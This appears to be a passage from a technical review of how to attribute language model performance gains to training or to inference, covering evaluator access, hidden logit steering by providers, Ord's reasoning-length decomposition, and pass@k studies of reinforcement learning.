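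For separating training from inference, access to a second version of a model can be more useful than deeper access to one version. Charnock and colleagues classify two training-side comparisons as black-box methods: sampling from checkpoints and sampling from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had no harmlessness training. An evaluator who can query both the helpful-only and ordinary versions could estimate how much harmlessness training adds to the refusal rate without seeing any activations. This comparison wouldn't be possible with access to the ordinary version alone, even if the evaluator could see all its activations.

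The labels also mean different things in different papers. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, system prompts and tool records of a deployed system but nothing from inside the model. This investigator knows the conditions that produced a response well, whereas the grey-box evaluator of Charnock and colleagues can measure the model's probabilities and change its weights. An access agreement should therefore list the artefacts it covers.

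Short evaluation periods limit what evaluators can do with their access. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so an estimate for the version that evaluators received may be wrong for the version released to the public.

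### Processing between the weights and the user

To separate training-time from inference-time contributions, the analyst also needs to know the response conditions, and users of a commercial model see only some of them. The provider may add a hidden system prompt, retrieve documents, adjust activations or change the logits before sampling.

Some of this processing is public knowledge. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that made the models worse at understanding images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested the models before the fix might have blamed training for errors that apparently came from the software around them.

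Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, considers processing that the provider keeps secret. The paper's central result is that outputs alone cannot distinguish it from learned behaviour. Suppose a model gives token i the probability pᵢ, and the provider wants it to be qᵢ. The provider can change each logit zᵢ to

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The softmax function then multiplies each pᵢ by qᵢ/pᵢ, which gives exactly qᵢ. This works for any target distribution that assigns no probability to tokens the model gives zero probability.

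For example, suppose a model recommends products A and B equally often. A provider that wants A to come up 80% of the time adds log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 to A's logit and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 to B's. Another provider trains its model to recommend A 80% of the time and adds nothing to the logits at inference. Both systems give the same answers with the same probabilities, so someone who queried each a million times still could not tell which provider had used which method. As with β and Δv, the data identify only the combined effect of training and inference.

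Camargo's proof treats one context at a time. A rule that imitated a retrained model in every conversation might have to be nearly as complicated as the model itself. A simple rule, such as a constant bonus for one brand name, could leave traces, for instance by making the name appear where it doesn't fit. But training could in principle produce the same oddity, so an analyst would still have to judge which explanation is more plausible. Camargo suggests that token probabilities can narrow the possibilities, but they help only if the interface reports them before the adjustment or the analyst has a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Otherwise, both systems in the example would report 80%.

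Even a trusted copy only partly solves the problem. If it recommends A 50% of the time and the commercial service does so 80% of the time, the difference could come from a hidden prompt, a different checkpoint or steering of the logits. Camargo proposes attestation, in which secure hardware signs a record of the weights, steering rules, sampling settings and code in use. Auditors could then check that the provider ran the system it had declared.

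Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers answers for political or commercial purposes, but text watermarking shows that steering answers is practical at scale. Systems such as SynthID-Text shift token choices slightly to leave a statistical mark that software can detect.

Hidden processing matters most to a user's own experiments when it changes partway through. If it stays constant, the difference between low and high effort is still a valid inference-time contribution for the service as a whole. If the provider updates the service after the low-effort runs and before the high-effort ones, the difference includes the effect of the update. Running the two conditions in random order over the same period largely avoids this problem. It doesn't help with training-side claims, because a user outside the provider can't separate the weights from everything else the provider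 holds constant.

### Behavioural stand-ins for closed models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use behavioural tests to infer from a model's outputs whether its weights store a fact. This let them compare 13 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5, without access to their weights or training data. They also argue that deeper access doesn't guarantee a better answer, because it is still unclear how reliably methods that read a model's internal states detect stored facts. That is a fair point in favour of behavioural tests, which can also cover closed models, including many of the systems people use most.

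Calderon and colleagues' interpretation depends on assumptions that outputs can't confirm. They accept that their test may miss some stored facts. They also measured storage with thinking disabled, by setting the effort or budget to zero, so that the models couldn't work an answer out. But they tested Gemini 3 Pro, and according to Google's current documentation, its thinking can't be turned off. Some of the facts they counted as stored in that model may therefore have involved reasoning, unless the researchers, most of whom work at Google, had a setting that the public lacks.

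In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) share Trott's objection to studying only finished models. They add that a science of AI should eventually be able to predict and change the outcome of training. A behavioural test of a finished model can't do either by itself. But many practical decisions, such as whether to pay for more reasoning, require measuring only the inference-time contribution, and access to a closed model is enough for that.

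For claims about training, a researcher can first try the behavioural test on an open model with public training data. If the test often classifies facts as stored when they are absent from the data, the model is probably guessing or inferring the answers. If it often classifies facts as missing when they appear many times in the data, the test may be too strict, or the model may not have learned them. Checkpoints and retraining can help distinguish these explanations. Using the test on a closed model still assumes that its error rates are similar there, but the researcher at least knows them for the open model.

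## Splitting a score gain between training and reasoning length

### Ord's procedure

Reasoning models score higher than the models they came from, and they also write far more text before answering. Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) gives a way to divide the gain between training and longer reasoning. The method uses only scores and token counts, so it works without access to the weights.

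Ord took Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can run with different reasoning budgets, and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had trained it from. He calls the older model the base model. But it was already an assistant with post-training of its own, so "starting model" is more accurate. The data came from Epoch AI, a research group that runs many models on the same benchmarks. The procedure has five steps:

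1. Plot the reasoning model's score at each budget against the logarithm of the number of output tokens.
2. Fit a trend to those points. On Ord's charts it is close to a straight line, score = a + b log₁₀ n, so each tenfold increase in the number of tokens n adds b points.
3. Read off the trend's value at n₀, the number of tokens the starting model used.
4. Subtract the starting model's actual score. The difference is the gain from training at a fixed length.
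5. Count the rest of the gain as the effect of longer reasoning. If the longest setting uses n₁ tokens, this is b log₁₀(n₁/n₀).

On MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, the trend was 6 points above the starting model's score at the same reasoning length. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added 28 points, which makes b about 19 points per tenfold increase in length. Ord did the same for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition.

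| Benchmark | Gain from training | Gain from length | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

### Why Epoch AI found an even split

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg used the same pair of models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and credited about half of the gain to each source. They measured the gain in pretraining compute instead of percentage points. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of a family of models to their scores, and used it to estimate how much compute the starting model would have needed to match the reasoning model. They then divided that figure by the starting model's actual pretraining compute to get the compute-equivalent gain. For the step from Sonnet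 3.5 to 3.7 with extended thinking, their central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

One way to split a score gain between training and reasoning length is to divide the gain with extended thinking on by the gain with it off. The result is the factor contributed by longer reasoning, and the gain with thinking off is the factor contributed by training. For example, if Sonnet 3.7's score rose by a factor of 3.2 with thinking off and 10 with it on, training would contribute a factor of 3.2 and longer reasoning a factor of about 3.1. Even when the two factors are equal, they need not add the same number of percentage points to the score.

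The two analyses also separate training from length differently. With extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5, because it did more of its working in the visible answer. Ho and Berg count the benefit of those tokens under training, and Ord counts it under length. On the MATH trend, doubling the tokens is worth about 6 points and tripling them about 9. Moving that many points from length to training would raise training's share of the 34-point gain from 18% to between 35% and 44%. The longer answers could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement on this benchmark, and the choice of unit may account for the rest. Ho and Berg mention the extra tokens as a source of uncertainty. Ord's treatment is better if the question is about length, since a token costs the same whether or not the interface labels it as thinking.

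### What the split assumes

Anthropic has described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Sonnet 3.5, which makes the assumed pair plausible but doesn't prove it. Ord argues that a mistake here would only help his conclusion, because any other improvements Anthropic made before the reinforcement learning would be included in the 6 points, so reinforcement learning would account for even less. He is right about the 6 points, but those improvements could also have raised the benefit of long reasoning. In that case, reinforcement learning would not deserve all the credit for making the other 28 points possible.

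The straight trend is a bigger problem on OTIS Mock AIME, where the starting model scores close to zero. A straight line extended downwards eventually predicts negative scores. An S-shaped curve flattens out, so it gives a higher score at the starting model's reasoning length and therefore a larger gain from training. Near 100%, the straight line overestimates the gain from further reasoning. Ord accepts that the line exaggerates the 92%, but says that the gain from training stays substantially smaller than the gain from longer reasoning whichever S-shaped curve is fitted.

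The most important gap in the two-by-two comparison is the missing score for the starting model, Sonnet 3.5, reasoning 30 times as long. Ord's procedure changes the weights first, so on MATH it attributes 28 of the 34 points gained to length regardless of that score. If Sonnet 3.5 would have gained nothing from the extra length, changing the length first would attribute all 34 points to training.

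Ord's explanation suggests that Sonnet 3.5 would have gained well under 28 points from longer reasoning. He says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to make productive use of much longer reasoning. This benefit only appears when the model reasons at length, so his procedure attributes it to length, although training produced it. The 28-point figure is useful to a customer who already has Sonnet 3.7, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 3.5 could have made the same gain by writing more, without the extra training.

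### Making a base model reason

With open models, researchers can fill in the missing cell. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. For Ai2's Olmo-3-7B, the two tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This raised accuracy on MATH-500, 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%. A version that Ai2 trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For another base model, Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about as high as reinforcement learning did.

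For Olmo, then, training alone added 33 points and the opening alone added 36. Adding both gains to the starting score of 42 would give 111, which is above the maximum of 100, so the interaction must be negative by at least 11 points. In the earlier invented example it was positive. Training and the opening can therefore largely replace each other, probably because reinforcement learning mostly made the useful opening more common. The opening's probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and after the first two tokens the base and trained models gave similar predictions for the same text. Later token choices can also matter. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies that recovered most of a trained model's accuracy by substituting its tokens at a few points where the choice of token was uncertain.

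The opening changed more than the length of the responses. The average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced responses about twice that length that scored worse than responses with no supplied opening. When Wang and colleagues cut all the responses off at the same number of tokens and scored them again, the "Okay" responses did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. A plot of score against tokens, like Ord's, would not show this difference because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of reasoning.

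The opening's effect also depends on training. In the data for Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of these data and trained the model again from the same checkpoint. Starting the answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited version. The effect of adding two tokens at inference can therefore depend on billions of tokens of training data. A recent base model may also have been trained on many examples of long reasoning before any reinforcement learning, so comparing it with a reasoning model won't show what reinforcement learning would add to a model trained without such examples.

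### Comparisons at a fixed budget

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty open models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Both models in each pair had the same token budget. All the starting models already reasoned at length, so the comparison leaves out the step from short answers to long reasoning that Ord studied.

A response that hits the budget before giving an answer counts as wrong. Accuracy is therefore f × r, where f is the share of responses that finish and r is the share of finished responses that are correct. A change in accuracy splits into two parts:

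finishing = (change in f) × (r after training)

reliability = (f before training) × (change in r)

Suppose a model finishes 40% of its responses and gets 80% of those right, for an accuracy of 32%. After training it finishes 70% and gets 84% of those right, for an accuracy of 58.8%. Finishing accounts for 25.2 points of the gain and reliability for 1.6. This split also depends on an order, since Yang gives the interaction to finishing, but here the other order would move only 1.2 points. (Yang separates off a third part for problems that only one of the two models solves, which depends on repeated samples and was small.)

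At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. Much of that gain disappears when the starting model has more tokens. Yang picked out problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65%, while the starting models rose from 38% to 59% with the larger budget. An evaluator who tested only at the smaller budgets might conclude that training had taught the models to solve these problems, when the starting models mostly needed more tokens.

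Training also did more than save tokens. For sixteen of the twenty models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its responses to a set of physics problems within the token budget used in training. At those budgets, reliability rose in all sixteen, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more responses added only 0.2 points. Some of the gain in reliability may still come from longer responses, because a budget only caps the number of tokens, and reinforcement learning with a generous budget often makes models write more. Ord's procedure controls for length more closely by comparing the models at equal numbers of tokens actually written.

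The choice of budget can therefore determine the result. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) also argues that a comparison between a base model and a trained one at one budget may not hold at another. It treats the range of budgets as part of any claim about what reinforcement learning adds.

The reasoning length allowed during training is a separate factor from the length allowed during testing. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) varied the training limit and kept the test limit at 4,096 tokens. Raising the training limit above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement on problems like those in training, but accuracy on problems of a different kind kept rising as the limit increased. Since every model had the same test limit, this improvement is a training-time contribution, even though it came from allowing longer reasoning.

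These experiments use small open models, and most start from models that had already learned to reason at length, so they don't update Ord's percentages. His 82%, 63% and 92% come from one pair of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Estimating the percentages for the reasoning models of 2026 would require a new pair of models and a new trend.

### How far each kind of compute goes

Dividing up a past gain doesn't show whether more training compute or more inference compute would produce the next one. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) addresses that question, starting from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The charts plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against the logarithm of compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from roughly 20%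 to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

Ord reads the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for inference. To produce the same gain, reinforcement learning must therefore grow by twice as many powers of ten, so its growth factor is the square of the factor for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference matches a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, and about a threefold increase matches a tenfold one.

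The 10,000-fold figure is sensitive to small differences in the slopes. Taking the rounded scores literally, the slopes are 30 points per tenfold increase in reasoning length and 16.5 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more reinforcement learning. Ord's second curve, which covers the training of o1 and its successor o3, rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. He also found that o3, with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord infers the increase from the pattern, so the GPT-5 comparison is weak support for the rule.

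The training curve also may not isolate the effect of training. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, responses grew longer during reinforcement learning when the token budget was large. If the same happened to o1, some of the rise on its training chart came from longer reasoning, and the slope for training at a fixed reasoning length would be even lower than Ord estimates.

Ord concludes that reinforcement learning initially added perhaps 1% to the cost of training a model, but reasoning 30 times as long multiplies the cost of every answer by 30. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI's reply from February 2026, accepts that reinforcement learning improves performance largely through longer outputs, and that more inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. It disputes the 10,000 figure and the claim that the higher cost persists.

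Epoch AI objects that Ord's slopes come from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord reproduces a later version of the o1 charts that shows the relative scale, which partly answers this objection. The objection that slopes depend on the training algorithm is harder to answer. In one study that Epoch AI cites, an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, although at much lower compute than OpenAI used. Doubling the training slope would close the gap Ord measured between training and inference.

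Epoch AI compares the cost of running two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. To score roughly 27%, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls by a factor of five to ten a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports the same range for frontier models on several kinds of benchmark, though it draws partly on Epoch AI's data.

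A gain can move from the inference-time category to the training-time category when newer models need fewer tokens to reach the same score. o4-mini needed a great deal of inference to reach 27% on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2, which has different weights, reaches that score with about an eighth of the tokens, so in a comparison at 5 million tokens the improvement would count as a training-time contribution. This doesn't contradict Ord's split of the Sonnet gain, which concerns a single step between two models.

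### Effort settings that barely change length

An analyst who repeats Ord's procedure on a newer model will probably vary its effort setting, which doesn't fix the number of tokens. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on six reasoning tasks at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the average number of reasoning tokens was almost the same at all three levels. It changed more on logic and relational problems, but token counts differed far more between tasks than between effort levels. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, and that the model learned during training how much to write for each kind of problem.

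That would make the length of an answer partly a training-time contribution, even when the user appears to control it. The evidence is limited to two models from one family, and to fairly short problems that may never have reached any limit. Hu and Wang tested whether effort changes how closely token counts follow human response times, but their main statistical tests were inconclusive. Output length changes much more in other models. In Epoch AI's tests, extended thinking multiplied Sonnet 3.7's output by 10 to 20.

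An effort setting that barely changes reasoning length can make length seem to have little effect on scores. If high effort produces only 10% more tokens than low effort, even a model with Ord's MATH slope would gain less than one point. Plotting scores against the tokens actually written, as Ord did, shows how little the length changed.

### Estimating ability and length together

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, put accuracy and reasoning length into one statistical model. It has an equation for each:

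P(model i answers question j correctly) = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)

log Tᵢⱼ = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + random error

The first is a test-score model like the one Qu and colleagues used, with ability θ, easiness b and sharpness a. Φ is an S-shaped curve much like σ. In the second, T is the number of reasoning tokens, ω is the typical log-length for the question, and τ is the model's "speed", which is higher for models that write less. φ measures how strongly speed affects length on that question, and ρ is the correlation between ability and speed across models.

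Fixing the variances of θ and τ at 1 sets their scales. Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters are then identifiable if at least three questions distinguish between models on ability, at least three do so on speed, and the a's and the φ's each have a positive sum. They ran more than 80 open models on four mathematics tests, some with two kinds of prompt, which gave 138 cases. ρ was strongly negative in every test, and more so in the harder ones, which means that more able models wrote longer reasoning. Using length as well as accuracy reduced the average error in predicting unseen answers from 0.27 to 0.18.

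The improvement comes from the statistical model using length as evidence of ability. If the correlation ρ between speed and ability is −0.8, as in the simulations, knowing a language model's speed exactly would cut the variance of its ability from 1 to 0.36 before it had answered any questions. On one competition test, a Qwen model with 14 correct answers and an average of 5,922 reasoning tokens ranked above another with 15 correct answers and 5,168 tokens. Ranking models this way may be sensible for predicting future scores, but it makes training harder to separate from inference because the ability estimate already includes credit for length.

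ρ also does not measure the effect of making a particular model reason longer. Each model determined its own response length, and training that improves mathematical ability may also teach a model to write more. Across models, this would produce a negative ρ even if extra tokens had no effect. The token limit of 10,240 may also strengthen or distort the correlation. Xu and colleagues consider the limit generous because human solutions to such problems rarely exceed 1,000 tokens. But Yang's starting models, which are similar in size, did not finish 10% to 44% of their MATH-500 responses with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and 3% to 8% with a limit of 16,000.

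The two equations could still be useful in a designed experiment that ran every model at several budgets. The first equation could then include a budget term with a separate coefficient for each model. Subtracting the starting model's coefficient from the trained model's would measure how much training had changed the benefit of longer reasoning.

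## Using repeated samples to tell new abilities from more frequent answers

A model can use more computation at inference by reasoning for longer or by answering the same question many times. If reinforcement learning raises a model's average accuracy, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now give correct answers more often to problems it could already solve occasionally. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but repeated samples can help.

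### The chance of at least one correct answer

Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The analyst doesn't know p, and replacing it with the observed share of correct samples gives estimates that are too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an estimator without this bias. The analyst draws n samples, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

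1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. If one of ten samples is correct and k = 5, half of the sets contain it, and the estimate is 0.5. Putting p = 0.1 into the first formula would give 0.41. A single batch of n samples yields the curve from pass@1 to pass@n.

### What it means when the curves cross

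Take an invented test with two problems:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one sample | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Chance of solving problem B in one sample | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Average pass@100 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

With one sample per problem, the trained model scores more than twelve times as high as the base model. The base model first scores higher at 35 samples. With 100 samples, the base model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model solves A but never B.

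If training had kept or raised the chance of success on every problem, the trained model's pass@k would be at least as high as the base model's at every k. Apart from sampling error, a crossing therefore shows that training made success less likely on at least one problem. Training may still have made other problems solvable. Suppose the test also had a problem C, which the base model solves with probability 0.02 and the trained model never solves, and a problem D, which only the trained model can solve, with probability 0.3. The base model would still be ahead at k = 100, by 0.65 to 0.50, although training had made D solvable. Finding such gains requires comparing the models problem by problem.

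*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests why training might help with A and harm B. It argues that this kind of reinforcement learning helps when the model's most frequent answer is correct, and does harm when the correct answer appears but another answer is more common. A correct answer with a probability of 0.02 could be the most frequent if the wrong answers are all different.

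### The evidence that training makes existing answers more frequent

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six tests ranging from school word problems to AIME. The starting models for coding and image problems had already received some post-training. They sampled both models in each pair at a temperature of 0.6, using the same prompt without worked examples. The largest k was 128 on some tests and 1,024 on others.

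The trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, and missed four that its starting model had solved.

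Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning helps models find correct answers more efficiently but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning, so the base model sets an upper limit on what they can solve. They also tested a model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's throughout, so pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model solves.

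Their own figures are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and at k = 256 all six versions scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On a harder test, three of the six were level with the base model or slightly above it. Longer training did lower pass@256, but only slightly. After 450 steps with GRPO, pass@256 on the training problems had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%, while pass@1 had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%.

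Later experiments found the same pattern. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. The trained model led by 9.5 points at k = 1 and 4.6 points at k = 128, but at k = 256 the two models scored 61.4% and 61.6%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, and finds that sustained training adds a modest improvement in reasoning.

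### Longer and different training

Perhaps these training runs were too short or too narrow. The ProRL models come from a much longer run that also covered logic puzzles and other tasks. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models against their starting model, a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Several of these researchers had helped develop ProRL.

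On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%. On AIME 2024, the starting model scored higher after 8,192 attempts, at 93.3% compared with 83.3%. But on three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Across all the tests, the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model had never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

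Chance accounts for some of those changes. If two identical models each attempt a question 1,000 times, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, exactly one of them will solve it almost half the time. But chance should produce about as many losses as gains, so on its own it is a poor explanation for 175 losses against 48 gains.

Average scores can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 samples. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on, but a growing number of losses outweighed them. Some of these gains may also be due to chance. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem in each sample, it has a 60% chance of failing in all 256 samples and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, without any training. Another experiment in the same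 paper provides better evidence. Updating the model only on problems where all eight samples had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) found a similar sequence in a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. This contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing answers more frequent, at least if a success within 1,024 samples counts as an existing ability.

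The training method matters too. A model can't learn from a correct answer that it never produces during training. If its chance of success on a problem is 0.02, 16 samples include a correct answer only 28% of the time, but 512 samples almost always do. *BroRL* (2025) continued training the second ProRL model, which had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With 16 samples per problem, its scores stagnated and then fell, while 512 samples worked better. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective instead. In one comparison, its version of Qwen3-4B solved every problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained version solved, and three more. Three is a small number, and the paper leaves a fuller test of new capabilities to future work.

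*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. The teacher supplies information that the base model may lack, so this result doesn't show what rewards alone can add.

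The evidence from *KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search for information, is weaker than it looks. *KARL* concludes that training taught the model something beyond what its base model knew, because the trained model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. But Yue and colleagues usually needed more than sixteen attempts to see the curves cross. In the invented two-problem test, the trained model also scored higher with two attempts (0.38) than the base model did with sixteen (0.28), although training had made no new problem solvable.

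Reinforcement learning can therefore enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts. The usual methods mostly raise the success rate on problems the base model can already solve, and at large k the trained model often solves fewer problems than the base model.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k gives full credit for a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. A base model that guesses more widely than its trained version could therefore score higher at large k without being able to solve more problems.

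In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude lucky guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the estimator of Chen and colleagues but replaces c with the number of samples in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each sample's reasoning several times.

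The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as usual. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition test, where the base model found correctly reasoned solutions within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

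Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer could improve a model's reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, rewarding correct answers will, on average, favour correct reasoning. They accept that this can fail when a model uses a faulty approach that happens to produce correct answers.

Yue and colleagues had checked by hand for guessing and found less of it. They looked at the AIME 2024 problems that their 7-billion-parameter base model solved in fewer than 5% of samples. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. Their check was careful but covered very few problems. Wen and colleagues checked far more samples, but used a fallible judge. Wrongly accepting bad reasoning would probably raise the base model's score, since that model produces more of it,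 while rejecting valid but untidy reasoning could lower the score and create part of the gap.

Even with a perfect judge, a lead for the trained model up to k = 1,024 wouldn't prove that the base model lacks the reasoning, because training may have raised the probability of that reasoning from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. But the result weakens the argument that the base model already solves these problems, because that argument depends on the base model's successes at large k.

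### Better answers from unchanged weights

If training mostly makes likely answers more frequent, a different sampling rule might do the same without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to the power α and rescaling. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

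Lowering the temperature also favours likely answers, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose one answer starts with token X and has probability 0.4, while three answers start with token Y and have probability 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities before normalising them, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for X and 0.6² = 0.36 for Y, so X comes up 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives 0.4² = 0.16 for X and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for Y, so X comes up 57% of the time because it leads to the most likely answer.

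Calculating these probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable it is relative to the old one. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. On MATH-500, the method used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

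The new sampling method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that the model reached after training with GRPO. Its pass@k was higher than the trained model's for every k above 1, and at large k it met the base model's curve. Lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy to 69.0%, so most of the gain didn't require the new method. The method's largest win over training was on a coding test where GRPO had lowered the tested model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so that win is weak evidence about training in general.

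In the two-by-two comparison, sampling alone added 25 points on MATH-500 and training alone added 29, so much of the gain doesn't require new weights. This doesn't show that training works by sharpening the same distribution. The size of the interaction between sampling and training also remains unknown without a score for the trained model with the new sampling rule.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* found much smaller effects with newer models. On MATH-500, the same method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three model pairs. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since these base models were already sampling at a temperature of 0.6. But when Karan and Du's results are measured from their own low-temperature baseline, the method still recovers about 61% of the gain. On AIME, the method did not consistently improve the newer models, while reinforcement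 learning roughly doubled Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

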